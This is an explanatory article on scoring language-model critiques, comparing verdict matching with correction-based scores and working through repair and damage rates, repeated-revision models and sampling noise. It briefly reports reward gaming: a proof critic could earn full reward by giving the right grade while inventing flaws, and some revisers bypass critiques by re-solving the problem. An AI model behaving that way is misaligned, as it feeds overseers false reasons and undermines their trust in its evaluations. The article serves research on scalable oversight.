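# Scoring critiques by whether they lead to correct revisions

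## Two ways to score a critique

In research on language models, a critique is a text that analyses an answer, usually by pointing out errors and suggesting changes. The model that writes it is called the critic. Some models write much better critiques than others. To measure the difference, researchers often consider the critique alone and check whether its overall judgement of the answer is right. They can also give the critique to a model that rewrites the answer, then check whether the new answer is right. The two methods can rank the same critiques quite differently.

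### What critiques are for

Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers. This works badly when raters cannot tell a sound answer from one that only looks sound, because the model may learn to write the second kind. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, which means supervising a model on work that people find hard to evaluate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) uses the narrower term "amplified oversight" for AI help that strengthens human checking.

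Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested critiques as a form of such help at OpenAI, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They asked people to find faults in summaries, with or without a model's critiques. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had added to mislead. People found that flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

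Coding agents produce more code than people can check thoroughly, so OpenAI trained a model to review it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that by October 2025 the model handled more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. When it leaves a comment, the programmer changes the code in 52.7% of cases. This figure measures uptake, which is how often the recipient of a critique changes the work in response, but not whether the change is an improvement.

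Critiques can also improve outputs without a human reader. *Turing Agent* (2026) notes that agents that do mathematics increasingly work by repeatedly writing, critiquing and revising a proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a system named Rethlas, in which one agent writes a proof and another reports critical errors and gaps, with hints for repair. The reviewing agent starts afresh each time and never sees how the proof was developed. The loop stops when a report contains no errors or gaps. Google's agent Aletheia divides the work similarly, and according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) it solved six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of research problems whose human solutions were unpublished at the time.

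### Who does what

The critic reads a question and an initial answer, then writes a critique. Researchers call this self-critique if the critic also wrote the initial answer, and cross-critique if another model wrote it.

A critique may have several parts. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask their critic to analyze the answer's strengths and weaknesses, then suggest improvements, then give a verdict, which explicitly states whether the answer is correct or incorrect.

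The reviser receives the question, the initial answer and the critique, and writes a new answer. Papers also call it the actor, generator, refiner or editor. It can be the same model as the critic or a different one. People can also take one of these roles. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained experts critiqued a model's descriptions of videos, and the model then rewrote the descriptions.

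A verifier determines whether an answer is correct. It can be, for instance, an answer key or a set of unit tests, which run a program and check its output. Where no verifier exists, researchers instead use a judge, which is a person or a model that rates or compares outputs.

With these parts in place, the two scores have short definitions:

- The verdict score is the share of critiques whose verdict matches the true correctness of the initial answer.
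- The correction score is the share of revised answers that are correct or, where only a judge is available, their average rating.

### Why critiques have no answer key

An arithmetic test is easy to mark because each question has one right answer, but a single mistake can have many good critiques. Suppose someone divides 180 by 2.5 and gets 75. A critic could write that the division is wrong, that 75 times 2.5 is 187.5, or that the quotient must be below 75. All three are good critiques, and they share almost no words. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the basic difficulty, since the task is open-ended and no single text can serve as the truth.

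Photography is an extreme case because critiques depend partly on taste. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,227 photographs from an online forum, each with three human critiques. They compared each critique with the other two for the same photograph using ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much wording two texts share in the same order. The higher of each critique's two scores averaged only 0.147, so a critique that shares little wording with the reference may still be competent. Model judges also disagreed widely. Four judges saw the same pairs of one human critique and one critique by a small model, and the rate at which they preferred the model's critique ranged from 9% to 81%.

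Other methods grade the text itself more carefully. In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) split a critique into its smallest separate claims. They measure what share of those claims are true, and what share of the claims in an ideal reference critique the critique covers. Writing references by hand takes a lot of effort, so they had the language model GPT-4 write them. The human critiques in their data averaged 3.3 claims and the references 7.0, so a short critique that points out the one error that matters could score poorly on coverage.

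Verdict scores and correction scores both get around the problem by grading something else that has an answer key. A verdict score grades the critique's verdict. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) built an early benchmark this way in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, and noted that it tests the verdict explicitly but the analysis behind it only implicitly. A correction score grades the revised answer. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CriticEval* that revisions in mathematics and coding are easy to check against known answers and test cases.

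### A worked example

A train covers 180 km in 2.5 hours. What is its average speed? The initial answer is 75 km/h, but the correct answer is 72 km/h. Four critics each critique this initial answer. We assume for now that the reviser does what each critique asks and divides correctly.

| Critique | Verdict score | Revised answer | Correction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong, the units should be m/s" | 1 | 20.8 m/s | 0 |
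| "Wrong, recheck the division" | 1 | 72 km/h | 1 |
| "Wrong, the answer is 72" | 1 | 72 km/h | 1 |
| "Correct" | 0 | 75 km/h | 0 |

Over the four critiques, the verdict score is 75% and the correction score is 50%. The whole difference comes from the remark about units. Its verdict that the answer is wrong is correct, but its reason is nonsense, and a reviser who acts on it changes one wrong speed into another. This remark gets the same verdict score as the advice to recheck the division, but a lower correction score.

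It does not separate "recheck the division" from "the answer is 72". The second is answer leakage, where the critique contains the correct answer and the reviser need only copy it. The critic may simply have solved the problem itself without looking for the mistake in the initial answer, though this doesn't matter to someone who only wants the speed. Leakage also happens in real critiques. Luo and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a problem about the price of razors, in which the critique correctly explains the error and then works out the right price.

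The same four critiques can also get different marks with different revisers. A strong reviser might ignore the critique, redo the sum and write 72 every time, so even "Correct" would get a correction score of 1. A reviser that cannot divide by 2.5 would fail after "recheck the division" and succeed only by copying the answer from a critique that states it.

Now suppose the initial answer had been 72, the correct answer. "Wrong, recheck the division" would then have a false verdict and a verdict score of 0. The reviser would probably recheck, get 72 again and keep it, for a correction score of 1. Correction scoring can therefore fail to penalize a false alarm when the revised answer is still correct.

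### Open loop and closed loop

Tang and colleagues call verdict scoring open-loop and their own method closed-loop, taking both terms from control theory, the engineering of systems that regulate themselves. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for its set hour however warm the room gets, whereas a thermostat closes the loop by measuring the room's temperature and switching the heater on or off accordingly. The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a textbook on feedback, defines a system as closed-loop when its parts connect in a cycle and open-loop when something breaks the cycle. A control textbook from Pearson calls the loop closed if the controller uses the measured output to compute its next action.

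For critiques, the output is the revised answer. The analogy is fair insofar as a closed-loop score depends on that answer and an open-loop score ignores it.

The thermostat's reading, though, changes what the heater does next, whereas a correction score in a benchmark goes into a table of results and doesn't affect the critic's next critique. The process runs in a straight line from critic to reviser to verifier. The loop closes fully when the result gets back to the critic, as it does when Xie and colleagues train a critic by rewarding it for revised programs that pass their unit tests. Several rounds of critique on one answer close the loop partly, since the critic sees the revised answer but not the verifier's finding. Calling a score "closed-loop" therefore means little more than that it takes the consequences of the critique into account.

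In control theory, feedback can introduce sensor noise into a system, as FBSwiki notes. Noise from the reviser similarly affects a correction score. The reviser may fail to use a good critique, or may produce a correct revision despite a bad one.

### The argument for correction scores

Tang and colleagues argue that a critique deserves a high mark if it leads to a better solution, and should therefore be scored by checking the solution. Xie and colleagues reason similarly. Because grading a critique directly is hard, they use its effect on the output as a proxy. Neither paper sets the argument out in steps, but it appears to need five premises.

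1. *A critique is good in so far as it improves the output.* This fits the mathematical agents well, because there the critique has no other job. Lan and colleagues also found that critiques with higher marks from their GPT-4 judge led to better revisions, so the effect of a critique and the apparent quality of its text tend to go together. The premise fits human oversight less well. A person deciding whether to trust an answer may only need to know that it is wrong and why. Human attention has a price too. Trębacz and colleagues value a review comment by the harm it prevents if it is correct, minus the cost of checking it, minus the damage it does if it is a false alarm. A correction score has no term for the reader's time.

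2. *A right verdict does not ensure that the critique improves the output.* The remark about units shows that this can happen. It is also common, at least in one audit by Tang and colleagues, where 26% of the critiques had a right verdict and were nonetheless of low quality. Even an accurate critique may change nothing if the system does not act on it, a failure that *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) reports for groups of models working on hard mathematics problems.

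3. *A verifier or judge can check the revised output more reliably than anyone can check the critique.* With an answer key this is hard to dispute, and Tang and colleagues restricted their benchmark to questions that have one. Even so, a key usually covers only the final answer, and a reviser can reach 72 by bad reasoning. For a photograph or an essay there is no key. Someone must then judge the revised work, and this may be no easier than judging the critique.

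4. *The improvement is due to the critique.* A reviser that solves the problem afresh gets the credit for its critic. Tang and colleagues acknowledge a shortcut of this sort, in which the model writes a new solution instead of critiquing the old one, and they worded their instructions to discourage it. A cleaner test is to let the reviser try again without any critique and see how much worse it does. Saunders and colleagues already made that comparison in 2022.

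5. *The result holds beyond the reviser used.* A benchmark reports a score for a critic, but what it measured was a critic together with one particular reviser. If "recheck the division" is useless to one model and sufficient for another, then the order in which a benchmark ranks critics could change with the reviser, and the score would describe the pair.

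## Scoring a critique by its verdict

Correction scoring takes more work than verdict scoring, because someone has to run a reviser and check what it writes. The extra work is worthwhile only if verdicts miss something important. That depends on how often critics reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, and on whether anyone intends to revise the answer.

### How verdict matching works

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICBENCH*, tested 17 models as critics by comparing their verdicts with the truth, a method that Tang and colleagues call verdict matching. It has four steps:

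1. The researchers took questions from 15 existing datasets, which cover mathematics, common sense, symbolic reasoning, coding and algorithmic tasks such as counting objects.
2. Eight models answered the questions, from small open models up to GPT-4. The finished benchmark contains about 3,800 of these answers.
3. A program compared each answer with the known solution. GPT-4 then checked the result, partly to catch right answers with wrong reasoning, and people reviewed the cases where GPT-4 and the program disagreed. In the end 51.6% of the answers counted as wrong.
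4. Each critic received a question with one of the answers and stated whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this verdict with the label from step 3.

The benchmark also has a correction task, but with its own separate score.

Lin and colleagues don't report the plain share of right verdicts. They use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the answers the critic calls wrong that really are wrong. Recall is the share of the wrong answers that the critic calls wrong. The formula is:

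F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A critic that flips a coin, which is the paper's baseline, has a precision of 51.6% and a recall of 50%, giving an F1 of 50.8. A critic that calls every answer wrong has the same precision but a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 68.1. That is higher than the score of every model in the benchmark except GPT-4 and, with one of the prompts, GPT-3.5.

Other formulas give such a critic a lower score. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models judge university-level proofs. They calculated each critic's accuracy separately on valid and invalid proofs, then combined the two in the same way as precision and recall. A critic that always answers "wrong" gets 0 under this formula because it fails on every valid proof.

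One CriticBench prompt asks for a verdict and no analysis. GPT-4 scored 81.6 with this prompt and 78.8 with a similar one that also asked for analysis. GPT-3.5 dropped from 69.9 to 51.4. A model can therefore get a good verdict score without writing a critique.

### Right verdicts with bad reasons

Tang and colleagues audited CriticBench by hand. They had the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique solutions that might be wrong, all to problems from CriticBench's section on competition mathematics. Graduate students in science and engineering then read each critique next to the correct solution and labelled it high or low quality.

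| Share of all critiques | High quality | Low quality | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 55.3% | 26.0% | 81.3% |
| Wrong verdict | 14.6% | 4.1% | 18.7% |
| All verdicts | 69.9% | 30.1% | 100% |

Of the critiques with a right verdict, 32% were low quality (26.0 out of 81.3). A verdict score gives these full marks.

The second row looks odd. Of the critiques with a wrong verdict, 78% were high quality, compared with 68% of those with a right verdict. Taken at face value, this means that the model wrote better critiques when it came to the wrong conclusion. The explanation is in the rules that the students followed:

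| Initial answer | Verdict | The critique is low quality if its analysis... |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Wrong" | misses the real error |
| Correct | "Correct" | claims that a step contains an error |
| Wrong | "Correct" | points out an error |
| Correct | "Wrong" | confirms that every step is correct |

In the last two rows, a critique with a wrong verdict counts as low quality only if it contradicts itself. In the train problem, where the answer of 75 km/h is wrong, a critique that says "the division is fine, so the answer is correct" misses the error but counts as high quality because it is consistent. A critique that points out the bad division and still concludes "correct" counts as low quality, although its analysis would be far more useful to a reviser.

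The labels for wrong verdicts therefore do not indicate a critique's quality. The labels for right verdicts make more sense, since a critique that misses the real error or invents one is bad by any reasonable standard. The 32% figure depends only on the labels for right verdicts, so it still holds. It supports the premise that a right verdict does not ensure a better output, but only indirectly, because the audit included no revisions. It also covers only one critic and one kind of problem.

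The paper's introduction wrongly states that verdict matching misclassifies about 30% of low-quality critiques as high quality. The figure in the table is 86% (26.0 out of 30.1), and the 30% may come from the 30.1% of all critiques that were low quality. The paper also reports using 100 problems, but one critique per problem would give whole percentages, and the table's are not whole. The smallest sample that fits all the numbers is 123 critiques, 100 with a right verdict and 23 with a wrong one. With a sample that small, the 32% has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points, and the gap between 78% and 68% could easily be due to chance.

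Kong and colleagues offer stronger evidence, from newer models. Their experts read 888 model-written proofs in full and marked the first fatal error in each invalid proof, along with any small, easily fixed slips. Eleven models then judged the same proofs and gave their reasons, which another model compared with the experts' notes. This grading model agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. When the reasons had to be right as well as the verdict, accuracy on invalid proofs fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. Accuracy on valid proofs barely changed, presumably because there was no fatal error to find.

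Critiques can also improve without raising the verdict score. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to grade proofs. They realized that it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right grade while inventing the flaws. When they began to reward sound analysis too, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, but the grades became no more accurate. The same model supplied the reward and measured this quality, so the real improvement may be smaller.

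A model that gives correct verdicts for bad reasons can do damage when it is used to train another model. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) studied models that pick the better of two answers and explain their choice. On one test, RRM-32B picked correctly 74.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1%, but the explanation missed the point in 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct picks and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. Lai and colleagues then used each of them to grade a third model during training. The third model kept improving with Qwen3-14B as its grader and got worse with RRM-32B. The two graders differ in other ways, so their reasons may not fully explain the result, but their accuracy could not have predicted it.

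Accuracy may also be getting less informative as models improve. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that accuracy no longer cleanly separates GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro from weaker judges, but that agreement between a judge's reasons and human reasons still does.

### Grading the analysis

If verdicts leave out the reasons, graders can score the reasons too. This is still open-loop scoring because it doesn't require a revised answer.

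The simplest way to score a critique is to ask a person or a model to rate it, but it's often unclear what the rating should reward. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, imagine two critiques of the same faulty program, one that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and another that makes two minor complaints and no false claims. To avoid combining these qualities into one number, they asked programmers to rate several things separately from 1 to 7, such as whether the critique missed any serious problem, whether it invented bugs and how helpful it was overall. Longer critiques tended to catch more real bugs but also to invent more.

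In most of the code, a programmer had deliberately inserted a bug and written a description of it. Raters agreed with each other more when they could see this description, which served as a simple reference critique.

References written by experts, like those of Kong and colleagues, are expensive. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write most of theirs and decide whether other models' reasons matched them. Gemini 3 Pro then had the fewest flawed explanations of all the models they tested, with a rate of 5.6% on the test where RRM-32B had 59.0%. A model is likely to do well against references it wrote itself. *Judging the Justification* (2026) objects to using references at all, because a reason can be valid and well supported without agreeing with anyone's reference.

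The claim-by-claim method of Sun and colleagues is more precise. It uses the F1 formula to combine the share of the critique's claims that are true with the share of the reference's claims that it covers. Suppose the reference for the train problem makes three claims: the answer is wrong, the mistake is in the division, and the speed is 72 km/h. "Wrong, the units should be m/s" makes one true claim and one false one, and covers one of the three, so its F1 is 0.4. "Wrong, recheck the division" makes two true claims and covers two of the three, so its F1 is 0.8. The second critique scores twice as high as the first, although both had the same verdict score.

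GPT-4 checks the individual claims and judges between 85% and 89% of them correctly, about as many as a graduate student did. The resulting scores matched human scores better than a plain GPT-4 rating from 1 to 7 did. However, the human scorers checked the same claims against the same GPT-4 references, so the comparison was bound to favor the claim-by-claim method.

### When a verdict is enough

Lin and colleagues knew that their score left out the analysis, but they defended it. They argue that in reasoning tasks, judging whether the answer contains an error matters most. More detailed criteria differ from task to task, and reliable human labels are expensive. GPT-4 is cheaper, but it makes mistakes and can't fairly grade its own critiques. A verdict score avoids these problems once the initial answers have labels. It also needs no reviser, so the reviser's skill can't distort it.

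Some systems use a critic mainly to choose between answers, so they rely mostly on its verdict. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues keep a pool of proofs and grade each one 64 times. The proofs with the best average grades go on to another round of revision, and the search can stop when a proof passes all 64 checks. Kong and colleagues' automatic grader runs eight checks and accepts a proof only if it passes all of them. In a test on 94 proofs, this rule raised accuracy on invalid proofs from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered accuracy on valid proofs from 81.4% to 79.4%.

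False alarms are harmful in a system that selects answers by their verdicts. A reviser may ignore a false objection to the correct answer of 72 km/h, but this kind of system would discard the answer. In tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all because it was too strict. For example, it treated harmless choices of notation as errors. A verdict score counts every false rejection, including many that a correction score might miss.

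Verdicts can also help people choose which answers to check. *ACT as Human* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o answered questions about medical images and got 69.85% right. People had time to check and correct only about 30% of the answers. When they checked a random selection, the final accuracy was 78.9%. When they checked answers that a critic had flagged as likely errors, it was 85.7% to 87.9%, depending on the critic. People still made the corrections, but they needed only the critic's flags, not its reasons.

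### Critiques that help people judge

The premise that a critique is good insofar as it improves the output has a more basic problem, because many critiques are for readers who want to evaluate a piece of work and don't plan to rewrite it. In peer review, for example, authors may revise their paper later, but the conference first has to accept or reject it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In a survey, people valued the reviews for catching technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed, but complained that the AI sometimes misread the papers.

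Saunders and colleagues showed early on that critiques can help such readers. In their experiment, people looked for faults in summaries, and those with assistance saw eight critiques by a model, which they could adopt or edit. Nobody rewrote the summaries. People found fault with 78% of model-written summaries with assistance and 54% without it. With assistance, their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

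The summaries with a deliberate flaw help to rule out the possibility that the model talked people into false complaints. Assistance raised the share of those flaws that people found from 27% to 45%, an increase of about two-thirds (the figure in the paper's introduction is 50%). The writers who had planted the flaws also checked everyone's other complaints. They considered 71% valid with assistance and 73% without, so assisted people found more faults and were about as accurate. A correction score would not measure this benefit, because there was no correction.

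McAleese and colleagues later found something similar for code. Programmers who started from a model's critique wrote more complete critiques than programmers working alone, and they invented fewer bugs than the model did by itself. Many of them deleted some of the model's comments, which probably explains why they invented fewer bugs.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI models debated the answer to a question in front of a judge. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setup, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be chance. The value of a criticism depends on the reviser who acts on it, and it seems to depend on the judge who hears it too.

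It's also hard to help people without misleading them, a point *Confirmation bias* (2025) makes about judges who can see the output of an AI system that is usually but not always right. *Human-AI Complementarity* compares several ways of showing human raters an AI fact-checker's work on cases where the AI was unsure. Most of them led people to rely on the AI too much, which helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong. The only one that did no harm was to show just the evidence the AI had found and its search results, which contain no verdict to score. Accuracy then rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on the cases the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on the others.

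## How a correction score is calculated

Researchers can score a critique meant to improve an answer by running the revision and checking the result. The score is easy to calculate, but it depends on which initial answers the critic receives, so a different set of answers can change how critics rank.

### The procedure

1. Draw a question and an initial answer from the benchmark.
2. Have the critic write a critique of that answer.
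3. Give the question, the initial answer and the critique to the reviser, which writes a new answer.
4. Have the verifier mark the new answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
5. Do the same for the other initial answers and average the marks.

As a formula:

correction score = E[V(x, y′)]

Here x is the question, y′ is the revised answer and V is the verifier's mark. E is the expected value, the average over all random draws in the first three steps. The critic and the reviser usually generate text with some randomness, so one initial answer can lead to several critiques, and each critique to several revisions. A benchmark estimates the expected value from a limited number of draws.

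Xie and colleagues define their training objective this way and hold the reviser fixed, so a critic can't score higher by being paired with a better reviser. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) also hold the reviser fixed in *Critique-RL*, but they first train it to follow critiques faithfully. Tang and colleagues instead have one model write both the critique and the revision, so a model that writes good critiques but solves problems badly gets a lower score than its critiques deserve.

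### Repairs and damage

The gain is the correction score minus the accuracy of the initial answers. A gain of 10 points could come from 10 repairs per 100 answers and no damage, or from 40 repairs and 30 cases of damage. To tell these apart, we need three quantities:

- a, the initial accuracy, is the share of initial answers that are correct.
- r, the repair rate, is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct.
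- d, the damage rate, is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong.

After revision, the correct answers come from two places. A share a of the answers started out correct, and 1 − d of those stayed correct. A share 1 − a started out wrong, and r of those became correct. Therefore:

accuracy after revision = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

Subtracting a gives the gain:

gain = (1 − a)r − ad

The formula only counts how many answers changed between right and wrong, so it holds exactly for any set of answers where the repairs and damage have been counted. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports these rates for 11 models that reconsidered their own answers. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6% accuracy, damaged 3.2% of its right answers and repaired 23.9% of its wrong ones. The formula gives a final accuracy of 92.1%, which matches the measured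 value.

Accuracy before and after revision does not determine the two rates. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) illustrates this with an older experiment in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 problems, reconsidered its answers and ended up with 183 correct. It may have repaired none of its nine wrong answers and damaged eight right ones, or repaired all nine and damaged 17, so the repair rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

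Papers also divide by different totals when calculating the rates. Suppose 50 of 100 initial answers are wrong and the reviser repairs 20 of them. The repair rate as defined here is 20 out of 50, or 40%, but some papers would divide by all 100 answers and report 20%. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) divides by all questions, so the gain is one rate minus the other. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) divides by the initially wrong and initially right answers separately in its main tables, but by all answers in some of its charts.

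The wording of a repair figure can also mislead. Xie and colleagues describe theirs as the fraction of initially incorrect solutions that become correct, but their numbers only add up as shares of all solutions. In one test, 7.88% of programs were correct at first and 11.76% were correct after critiques from their trained critic, with repairs of 4.73% and damage of 0.85% (7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76). The damaged programs were 0.85% of all programs but 11% of those that were correct at first.

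### How the initial answers affect the ranking

Take 100 initial answers, 50 of them correct, and three critics:

- Critic A repairs 20 of the wrong answers and damages 10 of the right ones, so r is 40% and d is 20%.
- Critic B never asks for changes, and the reviser leaves every answer alone.
- Critic C objects to everything. It repairs 25 answers and damages 25, so r and d are both 50%.

If the rates stay the same on other sets of answers, the correction scores are:

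| Initial answers | Critic A | Critic B | Critic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 40% | 0% | **50%** |
| 50% correct | **60%** | 50% | 50% |
| 90% correct | 76% | **90%** | 50% |

C is the best critic when fewer than 25% of the initial answers are correct, A is the best between 25% and 67%, and B is the best above that. C objects to every answer, which works well when all the initial answers are wrong because there are no correct ones to damage. A repairs wrong answers at twice the rate it damages correct ones. When 90% of the initial answers are correct, it still lowers accuracy by 14 points, because there are nine times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

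The share of initial answers that are wrong is therefore an important choice for benchmark designers. Tang and colleagues use both balanced and all-wrong sets.

The same effect appears in real results. Zhang had 29 models revise their own answers without help from another critic. Llama-3.1-8B, on grade-school mathematics, and Llama-3.1-70B, on yes-or-no reading questions, each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the larger model only 5.4%. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points, while the larger model's fell by 1.1. The smaller model had few right answers to lose because it started at 17.4% accuracy, while the larger one started at 89.3%.

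Revision raises accuracy only if r is greater than d × a/(1 − a). Reitich points out that this requirement grows quickly as initial accuracy rises. At an initial accuracy of 75%, the repair rate has to be more than three times the damage rate. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times the damage rate, so if d is above about 5%, revision lowers accuracy even with a perfect repair rate. A critic that helps today's model could therefore harm a more accurate one, even with the same repair and damage rates.

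The table assumes that each critic's rates stay the same from set to set, but they may not. Reitich had one model solve arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity with and without another model's worked solution, and measured how often the solution repaired or damaged an answer. These rates predicted accuracy on new problems with an average error of 0.8 percentage points when the mix of levels was the same. When the new set had only one level, the average error was 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced this error to 3.8 points.

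A critic could also have a high repair rate on one model's wrong answers and a low one on another's, because models differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. It suggests that such slips are easier to repair than a mistaken approach to the problem.

### Repeated rounds

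The reviser can pass its new answer back to the critic for another round. Xie and colleagues model this as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Here the state of an answer is either correct or wrong. A correct answer stays correct with probability p_cc, and a wrong one becomes correct with probability p_cw. In the notation used above, p_cc is 1 − d and p_cw is r. Each round then applies the same identity again:

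next accuracy = a × p_cc + (1 − a) × p_cw

Accuracy eventually settles where another round leaves it unchanged. Setting the next accuracy equal to a and solving for a gives:

long-run accuracy = p_cw / (1 − p_cc + p_cw)

Xie and colleagues imagine a weak critic, with p_cc = 0.7 and p_cw = 0.15, and a strong critic, with p_cc = 0.9 and p_cw = 0.3. In both cases 10% of the initial answers are correct. The model gives these accuracies:

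| Rounds | Weak critic | Strong critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 36% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 51.6% |
| 5 | 32.2% | 69.9% |
| Long run | 33.3% | 75% |

The long-run accuracy doesn't depend on the initial accuracy. If half the answers were correct at first, the weak critic would eventually lower accuracy from 50% to 33%. Critic A from the earlier example has a long-run accuracy of 67%, the point where it repairs as many answers as it damages. It therefore does harm when the initial accuracy is above 67%.

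Xie and colleagues also ran a simulation, and its results are not the long-run accuracies in the table. In it, a classifier checks every attempt and the system picks one of those accepted. Their better classifier accepts 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 75% of the attempts are correct, about 91% of the accepted ones are. If only 10% are correct and there are no critiques, 28% of the accepted ones are correct, so selection alone can improve the final answer.

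The same caution applies to *EnGRICH* (2026). It tests critiques by giving them to two fixed models, but it reports the improvement from a whole procedure of sampling, selecting and editing answers. Some of that improvement may not come from revision.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the Markov model on eight language models and eight datasets in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated the two rates from one round, and the accuracy these predicted over five rounds was close to the measured accuracy. When they artificially set the initial accuracy of Llama3-8B to values between 0% and 100%, it converged to the same final accuracy each time. The models revised by answering the question again and were given only their latest answer, as the theory requires. A critic that has access to earlier rounds might behave differently.

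The model's main weakness is that it assumes the same repair rate for all wrong answers in every round. Suppose a critic always repairs half of the wrong answers, never repairs the other half, and does no damage to correct answers. After one round its repair rate appears to be 50%, so the formula predicts that accuracy will approach 100%. But accuracy won't improve after the first round, because the only wrong answers left are ones the critic can't repair.

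Programming tasks look somewhat like this. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* studied repeated repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that whether a program recovers depends overwhelmingly on the task. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026), GPT-4o wrote configuration files for computing infrastructure, with up to four attempts per task. It passed 83% of the tasks on its first or second attempt and used all four attempts on 16%, so only about 1% took exactly three. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) avoids the problem by giving each question its own pair of probabilities. This is more realistic, but estimating the probabilities requires revising every answer many times.

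### Sampling noise

Critic A scored 60% on the balanced set, 10 points more than a critic that does nothing. With 100 answers, the 95% margin of error is about nine points, so this lead is barely distinguishable from luck. With 1,000 answers, the margin would be under three points.

The repair and damage rates are noisier than the overall score because each is based on only some of the answers. A's repair rate of 40% is based on 50 answers and has a margin of error of about 14 points. In Zhang's results for Llama-3.1-8B, the gain is calculated from all 1,319 answers and has a 95% interval of 22.9 to 28.4 points. The damage rate is calculated from only the 230 answers that were correct at first, so its interval is wider, from 14.2% to 24.3%.

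Researchers can reduce some of the noise by drawing several revisions for each critique. If a critique leads to a correct revision 60% of the time, a single revision gives it a mark of either 0 or 1, while the average of ten is likely to be much closer to 0.6. For n initial answers with one critique each and k revisions per critique, the variance of the score is roughly:

variance = (B + W/k) / n

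B measures how much the chance of a correct revision varies from one initial answer and critique to the next. W measures how much the marks vary across repeated revisions that use the same critique. More revisions per critique reduce only the part of the score's uncertainty that comes from W. Researchers need more initial answers to reduce the rest.

Treating repeated runs as new questions makes results look more certain than they are. *Speculative Correction* (2026) compares a system that refines draft answers with a reference system on 257 programming problems, using six random seeds per problem, for a total of 1,542 matched pairs of answers. It calculates the uncertainty of its main scores by resampling problems rather than pairs, because six attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If all six always agreed, treating the pairs as independent would make the margin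 of error less than half as wide as it should be.

Another option is to remove the reviser's randomness. Xie and colleagues had the reviser always choose the most likely next piece of text, though they still sampled the initial answers and critiques at random and averaged over five seeds. Removing the reviser's randomness makes the results steadier, but a critique that would usually lead to a correct revision can still fail on the one revision it gets.

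### What the verifier misses

Verifiers make mistakes even on tasks with an answer key or unit tests.

In the train problem, a reviser might read 2.5 hours as 2, subtract 36 km for a stop that never happened, and divide the remaining 144 km by 2. This gives the correct answer, 72 km/h, so the revision gets full marks if the key covers only the final answer. The initial answer can also reach 72 through bad reasoning. If the critic points out the bad reasoning and the reviser fixes it, the answer is still 72 and the score is no higher than if the critic had said nothing. If the reviser makes a mistake while fixing it and gets a wrong answer, the critique counts as damaging.

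Models can often repair answers to multiple-choice questions by guessing. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tells models which of their answers to four-choice questions are wrong, and notes that a model could repair 33.3% of them by guessing among the remaining options. The one-word critique "Wrong" could therefore score 33% on a set where every initial answer is wrong. On yes-or-no questions it could score 100%, since the reviser only has to switch answers. Three of the eight datasets that Tang and colleagues use are multiple-choice, so a repair there is weaker evidence of a good critique than a repair on an open mathematics problem.

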